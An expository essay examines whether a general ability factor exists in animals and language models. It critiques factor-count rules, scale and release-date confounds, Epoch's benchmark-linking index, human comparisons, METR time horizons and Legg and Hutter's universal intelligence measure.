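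A general factor can also exist between groups without existing inside any of them. Here are invented scores for eight animals on two tests:

| | Scores on the two tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2), (4, 4) | 0 |
| Species B | (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9) | 0 |
| All eight animals | | 0.86 |

Within species A and within species B, an animal's score on one test doesn't predict its score on the other. The pooled scores correlate strongly only because species B does better on both tests, perhaps because both suit its eyesight. Scores can also correlate within each species but not between species. Healthier animals might do better than others of their species on every test, while the species specialise in different tasks, so their ranking changes from test to test.

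Evidence from individual pigeons can't show that pigeons, crows and apes belong on one scale of ability. Great apes had high overall scores in Deaner's comparison of primate genera, but this doesn't show that individual apes differ along a general dimension. Similarly, newer AI models may beat older ones on every test even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths.

### The evidence from animals

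Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) studied tamarins, a kind of small monkey, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*. They noted that most earlier work had used rodents or compared larger groups of species, and they wanted to test individuals of one primate species on a broad range of tasks. In 2017, Burkart and her colleagues judged the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted more evidence that the statistical factor in animals reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Rodent studies increasingly provided this evidence, while researchers had hardly looked for it in primates or birds. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) extended the work to pigeons, which researchers often test on tasks similar to those they give people and other primates.

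General factors in animals account for between 30% and 60% of the variation in scores, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds. The lower figure requires only weak correlations between tasks. With six tasks, the formula above gives 30% when the average correlation is 0.16. Six unrelated tasks would give 17% in a very large sample, and chance correlations would raise that figure in a small one. A share of 60% would require an average correlation of 0.52.

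The bird study also mentions two criticisms of this research. The size of the factor depends on which tasks are in the battery, and a factor can appear because the tasks all use the same mechanism, such as associative learning. If every task requires a bird to learn which colour hides food, the scores may correlate without measuring the bird's memory for places. Contextual variables could also produce a factor, since a bird that is less afraid of the equipment might do better on every task.

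*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combines a meta-analysis with a reanalysis of existing data. Most animal studies still use statistical methods that reduce many scores to one or a few dimensions, and Poirier and colleagues argue that these methods can mislead when researchers apply them incorrectly. In one case they had data on how closely the animals were related, so they could look for genetic links between traits. They used *mixed models*, which divide variation among several sources, and kept each cognitive trait separate. This revealed genetic associations that combining the traits would have hidden. For example, if two of five abilities share genes, an analysis of one overall score cannot identify which two.

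Some of the commentaries published with Burkart's article questioned the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and object to using a pattern in test scores to draw conclusions about how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their main objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also have concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

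These critics can accept every reported correlation, so more correlations will not settle the dispute, but experiments might. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that causal experiments on the biology of *g* are feasible only in animals. If changing one brain process improved performance on many otherwise unrelated tasks, that would be direct evidence of a shared cause.

### General factors among language models

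Kearns describes an influential early study of language models, which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between scores on any two of the 12 tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but could not fit an acceptable statistical model of that kind. They settled on one large factor that affected every test and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They named the large factor "artificial general ability", and it accounted for about 66% of the variation.

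Studies of newer models have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 and the largest dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

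Other researchers have found several factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues identified three in 2023, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Aviya Maimon and colleagues reported eight in 2026. Kearns kept five factors in an analysis of 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
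|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 2, including a general one |
| Maimon and others, 2026 | 60 | 44 | – | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 or 4 |

### Why the number of factors depends on the rule

Before fitting a factor model, an analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Many rules for this use *eigenvalues*, which measure how much variation each dimension accounts for, with one test's variation counting as 1. In Zhu's data, the largest of the 12 eigenvalues is 9.53, which is 79.4% of their total of 12, and the next is 0.91.

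Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more than a single test does. It keeps one factor here. *Parallel analysis* compares the eigenvalues with those from random numbers, because chance correlations also produce some large ones. In random tables of the same size, 95% of the largest eigenvalues fell below 1.79 and 95% of the second largest below 1.57, so parallel analysis also keeps one factor. The *Bayesian information criterion* scores a model better the more closely it fits the data and worse for each extra parameter. For the same test scores, the model with four factors does best on this criterion.

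The size of the study also affects these rules differently. With 60 models and 44 tests, as in Maimon's study, random scores would produce more than ten eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule can keep factors that are only noise. Maimon's group also used a threshold for the total variation explained. Parallel analysis allows for chance, but it can detect smaller factors in larger samples. With 4,395 models, as in Kearns's study, random data would produce eigenvalues only slightly above 1. Kearns may therefore have found more factors partly because the sample was larger, as well as because the tests were different.

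The choice of tests matters as much as the rule. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten multimodal models puzzles adapted from tests of human cognition. One was a version of Raven's matrices, in which test-takers pick the picture that completes a pattern. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence of a separate ability. The models' combined score on all the adapted puzzles correlated at 0.86 with the same average. Still, most standard benchmarks use text, and a battery with more tests of visual reasoning might well need a second factor.

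### Scale and release date as shared causes

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation largely disappears. Model size could link benchmark scores in the same way. To estimate how two tests would correlate among models of equal size, statisticians use the *partial correlation*:

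r₁₂ with size held fixed = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, and each correlates at 0.8 with size. The result is (0.73 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.25, so size would account for most of the relationship. But if each test correlated at only 0.5 with size, the result would be 0.64. The argument therefore depends on how strongly scores correlate with size.

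Kearns measured this by fitting a curve to predict each BIG-Bench Hard score from a model's number of parameters. The curves accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the task. After Kearns removed the predicted part of each score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension still accounted for about 49% of the variation, down from 62%. A measure of scale that included training data might have lowered the correlations further.

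Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory proxy for scale. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But that model also converts the scores with a logistic formula like the one in item response models, and when Kearns used the conversion without adding size, the two largest factors still accounted for 41% and 37%. The conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the large factor. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence that scale matters, but it leaves much of the general pattern unexplained.

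Developers of leading models often don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted instead for release date, which stands in for the better data, training methods and hardware that come with newer models. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. After the adjustment, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is uncertain and there may be no drop at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

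### The reply that scale raises a real ability

The ability behind a correlation may be real even if size or date explains the correlation. Older children are better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, so comparing only children of the same age would lower the correlation between the two, even though the older children really are more able. Similarly, a larger network might have a better general ability to reason, which raises its score on every test, or size might improve each skill separately. The partial correlation can be the same in both cases because its formula does not include how size affects the scores.

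*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that size raises a general ability. It analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, using a statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. After allowing for differences in tuning and in who had submitted each model, it found that the general factor rose reliably with size, while most of the separate factors hardly rose. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, on which larger models had an additional advantage.

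However, a general factor in such a model includes whatever the benchmarks share, so it would also rise if greater size improved six separate skills at once. Researchers could distinguish one ability from several skills by comparing different ways of improving an AI system. If all improvement comes through one ability, more parameters, better data and longer training should raise the various scores in the same proportions. Hardy and colleagues report that language models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the separate factor for an instruction-following test and lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Some kinds of training therefore change particular skills without changing all of them together.

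### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu mainly asked whether four economic benchmarks, which test work such as professional tasks and banking procedures, measure something that academic tests don't. After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis of the correlations still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

The other way is to test whether several factors predict scores better than a single average does. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either each model's average on the eleven or three factors computed from them. For the four economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

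Both results can be correct because the structural test requires much more of a second factor. The leading dimension accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation in the unadjusted scores, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass parallel analysis, the second dimension would need more than 1.57 units, or nearly two thirds of what is left, but it has only 0.91. It therefore doesn't count as a factor under this rule, but it could still help predict which of two models with the same average will be better at banking tasks.

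The predictive result depends on the method, though, and Zhu used four. Ridge regression and elastic net, which add up weighted inputs, predicted all four economic benchmarks better from three factors than from the simple average. The reverse was true of random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the models into groups. Zhu relies on ridge regression because it made the smallest errors with either kind of input and because the methods that split the data had only 96 models to learn from. But Zhu had not specified, in the plan written before the analysis, which method would decide the question.

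Three factors could also beat the average even if only one ability exists. Some benchmarks measure that ability more accurately than others, so the best estimate of it would give them more weight. A simple average weights all benchmarks equally, while a regression on three factors can adjust the weights. A fairer test would compare the three factors with the best single score from a one-factor model. Zhu tried the first factor alone, and it accounted for only 11% of the variation, but it came from the three-factor solution and is a poor substitute for a factor fitted on its own.

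The gain is also not specific to economic work, since three factors improved the predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks too. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu concludes that the battery contains information that a single index does not capture, but does not claim that the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability.

An overall score is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models but a weaker basis for the final choice. Hardy's results also support this. Ranking models by the general factor instead of their leaderboard score changed the order only moderately (the two rankings correlated at 0.86). Only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%.

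### What the factor says about other architectures

The evidence for a general factor in AI comes almost entirely from transformer language models. These learn from similar text by similar methods, which alone could make their strengths similar. Hardy and colleagues found that architecture accounted for only about 4% of the variation in leaderboard scores, while the model's contributor accounted for about 9%. That 4% mostly reflects differences between versions of the transformer, so it is weak evidence of how a recurrent network or a reinforcement-learning agent would compare.

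A factor analysis can easily miss an unusual architecture. Arora's recurrent models fell behind transformers mainly at recalling details from long texts. If a researcher added ten such models to a sample of 4,000 transformers, the correlations would barely change. The general factor would still predict long-text recall well for the transformers, but it would overestimate recall for the recurrent models. A single score would describe the Tiny Recursive Model even less well, because it solves ARC puzzles but can't read a sentence. The same caution applies to indexes that rank all models on one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

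Researchers can check whether a factor fitted to one kind of system also applies to another by using it to predict the second kind's scores on held-out tests. If the errors are no larger than for new systems of the original kind, and aren't consistently too high or too low, the factor is useful for both. If a recurrent model keeps scoring lower than predicted on recall and higher on something else, its general score leaves out an important difference. The check requires tests that both systems can take, so it would work for two language models with different architectures but not for a language model and a pigeon.

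## Placing models and humans on one scale by linking benchmarks

Researchers can place two language models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both. They need these links because each benchmark distinguishes between models for only a short time. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Newer models such as o1 and o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index, now from 41 benchmarks.

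### How the links work

The method treats a whole benchmark much as an item response model treats a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that level score close to zero, and models far above it score close to 100%. The less the questions vary in difficulty, the more steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings, which can put players and puzzles on the same scale.

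Suppose model A took only benchmark 1, model C only benchmark 2, and model B both. The figures in brackets are predictions for benchmarks the models did not take.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

The analyst starts by giving benchmark 1 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A's score of 50% then puts A at 0, and B's score of 88% puts B at 2. The analyst assumes for now that benchmark 2 also has a slope of 1. The formula gives 27% for a model 1 unit below a benchmark's difficulty, so B's score of 27% on benchmark 2 puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3. C's score of 73% on benchmark 2 puts C 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4.

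The order of the models would be the same with any positive slope, but the distances between them would change. With a slope of 0.5, benchmark 2 would have a difficulty of 4 and C would be at 6. B's single score on benchmark 2 isn't enough to determine both the slope and the difficulty, so the analyst needs at least one more model that took both tests, and preferably several, since real scores contain errors.

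An unusual linking model also distorts the scale. If B's developer had trained it specifically for benchmark 2 and it had scored 50%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall from 3 to 2. C would then drop from 4 to 3, even though its score hadn't changed.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that every remaining model linked at least four. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

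The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, but they could have doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope without changing any predictions. The published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, and Epoch AI warns that index values mean nothing by themselves.

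Epoch AI regards the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, a criticism also made of item response scales in general. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the evidence included Anthropic's progress on the index. A claim about speed needs equal intervals, so if the formula stretches the top of the scale, some of the acceleration is not real.

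### What one number predicts and what it misses

A single capability number predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on benchmarks in other subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. Some of this correlation comes from including models released years apart, which rank the same way on almost any test. The method also takes little work, because it reuses existing results.

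The method is less reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, which Ho and colleagues think makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second dimension in the index's data. The method was *principal component analysis*, a relative of factor analysis that finds weighted sums of the scores to account for as much variation as possible. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on the second component if they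 did well on tests of computer use and office tasks but badly on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics.

The five models with the highest scores on this component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The errors in Ho's predictions follow a similar pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Two models with the same index value can therefore have predictably different strengths.

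Claudiness also bears on why one number summarizes the scores so well. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The evidence is weak because the second component is small. But if the contingent explanation is right, a high index value partly reflects what developers chose to work on, and it may poorly predict performance on a task that none of them prioritized.

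### Adding people to the scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale to make the numbers easier to interpret. It collected published human scores, sorted them into groups such as "average human", "skilled generalist" and "domain expert", and treated each group as another model. When it included all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above skilled generalists and domain experts.

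The human groups had taken different tests. Most of the scores for average humans came from common-sense tests that AI models had done poorly on. Nine people without special training averaged 84% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and three volunteers got everything right on a test of visual physics. The generalists and experts had mostly taken difficult science tests such as GPQA Diamond, on which experts scored 81% in one study and 70% in another.

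The difficulty of each test on this scale depends almost entirely on the models' results, because there are so many more models than human groups. It therefore doesn't show which of these tests people find harder. Suppose a puzzle test has a difficulty of 4 for models, a science test has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. Average people who score 84% on the puzzles land at about 5.6, while experts who score 81% in science land at about 3.5. The formula then predicts that the average people would score 97% on the science test. But on GPQA Diamond, a real science test, even skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

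The lab's main analysis left out eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles, and kept technical and scientific ones. The human groups then came out in the expected order:

| Human group | Capability | When the best models passed it, by the lab's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
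| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not yet |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same capability as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had 2.81.

Leaving out the eight benchmarks is reasonable if the conclusion covers only technical and scientific tests, and the lab states that limit. But the lab kept benchmarks based on whether people and models seemed to find the same things difficult, so the sensible ranking of the human groups afterwards is not evidence that people and models share a scale. The choice also favours the models in any broader comparison, because it removes tests on which ordinary people had outscored them. Summarising the result as "AI passed the average human in late 2022" would be misleading.

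The lab suspected that missing data had caused the strange ranking. To check, it put the eight benchmarks back and filled some of the gaps with estimates of each group's missing scores. Most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, though average humans still ranked higher than they should have. This only weakly supports the lab's explanation, because the estimates already contained the assumption that experts would do better.

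Real data would probably correct the order of the human groups, because experts should do at least as well as other people on common-sense questions and much better in science. It would not correct the comparison with models, because a single score for average people would have to fit both excellent results on the puzzles and near-guessing in science, while many models had the opposite pattern. This is differential item functioning again, but it affects whole benchmarks instead of individual questions.

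Most of the human groups had only two to four scores, and some of these were not ordinary test results. The skilled generalists' score on one mathematics benchmark came from a single doctoral student. One of the expert committee's two scores was the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other. The "top performer" combines the best GeoBench player with a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who scored 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-V3 had also scored 90% on a sample of MATH problems in 2024, so the group's very high position probably comes more from the GeoBench score. The lab forecast that models would reach that position around October 2027, but the date means little because the position does not correspond to any actual person.

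### Four abilities in place of one

In September 2026 the same group published a version with four abilities. Each model or human group has a separate value for each ability, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a loading, λ, for how much it draws on each one:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

Here *d* is the difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a multiple-choice test with four options. The loadings can't be negative, so more of any ability never lowers a score. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The group also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but could not find a stable solution.

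With the new formula, the group could put back the benchmarks it had removed. It named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, visual physics | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
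| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and science quizzes | Below people, but no leading model had taken the main tests |

The models' lead in science partly reflects how much they can remember, since even chemists with doctorates scored only 43% on one chemistry benchmark, while the best model scored 81%. The human lead on the older quizzes is over models from mid-2024 or earlier. The fluid intelligence comparison predates GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

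Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the group had to estimate four abilities from an average of about six scores per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted the data equally well. When the group repeated the calculation, even the four abilities it identified differed from run to run.

The group added two assumptions to narrow the choice. It required human groups to follow a fixed order on every ability, with domain experts at least as good as skilled generalists and a committee at least as good as one of its members. It also assumed that each new release in a family of models would improve on the last, by more if more time had passed, though strong evidence could override this. With only the human order, the runs still split between two sets of abilities, but all ten produced the same set when both assumptions were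 used.

The runs still disagreed about where people belong. In four of the ten, the human groups were an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence than in the other six. In those four runs, the best models were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks but remained below average humans on fluid intelligence. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The main results use the solution from the other six runs, but this doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being right, because the solution a run settles on can depend on where it starts.

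The evidence that one number is not enough is much stronger. The group tested how well different versions predicted scores that were not used to fit them. The final version scored about 1,000 points higher than the single index on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. A version with four abilities but without the extra assumptions came within about 107 points of the final version, so most of the improvement came from the additional abilities.

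Fixing the order of the human groups is easier to defend than removing benchmarks, because it rests on a plausible belief about people and leaves open whether a model is above or below them. But the new version then can't independently confirm that experts outrank average people, which was the result that had gone wrong before. The human positions on agentic tasks, where the two solutions differ most, also depend on only a few measurements.

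### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, rather than treating people as test-takers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The people are skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they receive roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. The time the AI takes does not count.

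METR then fits a separate curve for each model:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the task length at which the two terms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.6, so the model should complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

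METR's time horizon estimates rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tests contained too few long tasks. METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took humans eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. As models become too capable for the tests, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

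METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

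### Whether hours measure capability

The hours in a model's time horizon measure the length of tasks. Although working time is on a ratio scale, we can't conclude that a model with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon unless we know how much harder a four-hour task is for AI than a two-hour one.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty changed with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it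 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flexible curve predicted success on new tasks better than METR's straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. When they rescaled these abilities to match METR's horizons, the two sets of values agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress on these software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take people weeks.

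On average, the time people need for the software tasks predicts fairly well how hard the tasks are for AI, but individual tasks can be much easier or harder than their length suggests. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. METR notes that people build programs step by step, while AI agents often write them in one attempt, so a task that is long because it needs a lot of code may not be hard for AI.

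Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found it to be a poor guide, one by METR on video understanding and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of jobs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model has no single horizon to compare with a person's.

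The human times also contain errors. METR treats the average successful time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all the tasks in the same proportion leaves the growth rate unchanged. The rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which the available data could not rule out.

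Some forecasters combine the two scales by converting index values into hours. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

An error of 0.2 in capability doubles the result, and the ten best models in Ho's analysis were all within about 0.2 of each other. The conversion is even riskier for models with horizons above 16 hours, because METR's older tests could not be used to check it in that range.

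*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted in this way with figures from research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, whereas work inside a company involves colleagues, earlier decisions and unclear goals. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

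## Scales defined by tasks instead of by test-takers

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of the models that attempted it, and METR measures the length of each task by how long professionals took to complete it. A different sample of models or people would give different numbers. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining difficulty in terms of the task itself. In a memory test for rats, for example, they can count the smells that the rat has to remember. A rat's score on such a scale would not depend on who else took the test.

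In the sum used to describe Bitterman's goldfish, A + C − D, this approach provides the difficulty, D, in advance. It does not separate ability, A, from the effect of the test conditions, C, so a rat with little interest in the reward would still appear to have a poor memory.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Like animal researchers, Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that every test-taker would understand instructions. Their formula is

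Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

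The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

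IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have very low universal intelligence. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and thought that some learning algorithms might compare well with people.

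### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, the *reference machine* sets that language. In an environment called Repeat, an agent earns rewards by making the same move as last time, and in one called Alternate, by making a different move. One agent always repeats and another always alternates, so each collects a total reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A third agent tries both strategies, keeps the one that works and collects 0.9 in each environment.

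Suppose that machine 1 can describe Repeat in 2 bits and Alternate in 5. Machine 2 has a built-in command for alternating, so it needs 5 bits for Repeat and 2 for Alternate. The first agent's score on machine 1 is 2^(−2) × 1 + 2^(−5) × 0 = 0.25, and the other scores follow in the same way:

| | Always repeats | Always alternates | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.253 |
| Machine 2 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.253 |

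The first two agents have swapped places, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed. A theorem limits how much longer a program can get when the machine changes. Any machine can simulate any other with the help of a translation program, so the change adds at most the length of that translation program. But a difference of only three bits changes a weight eightfold, which was enough to reverse the ranking here.

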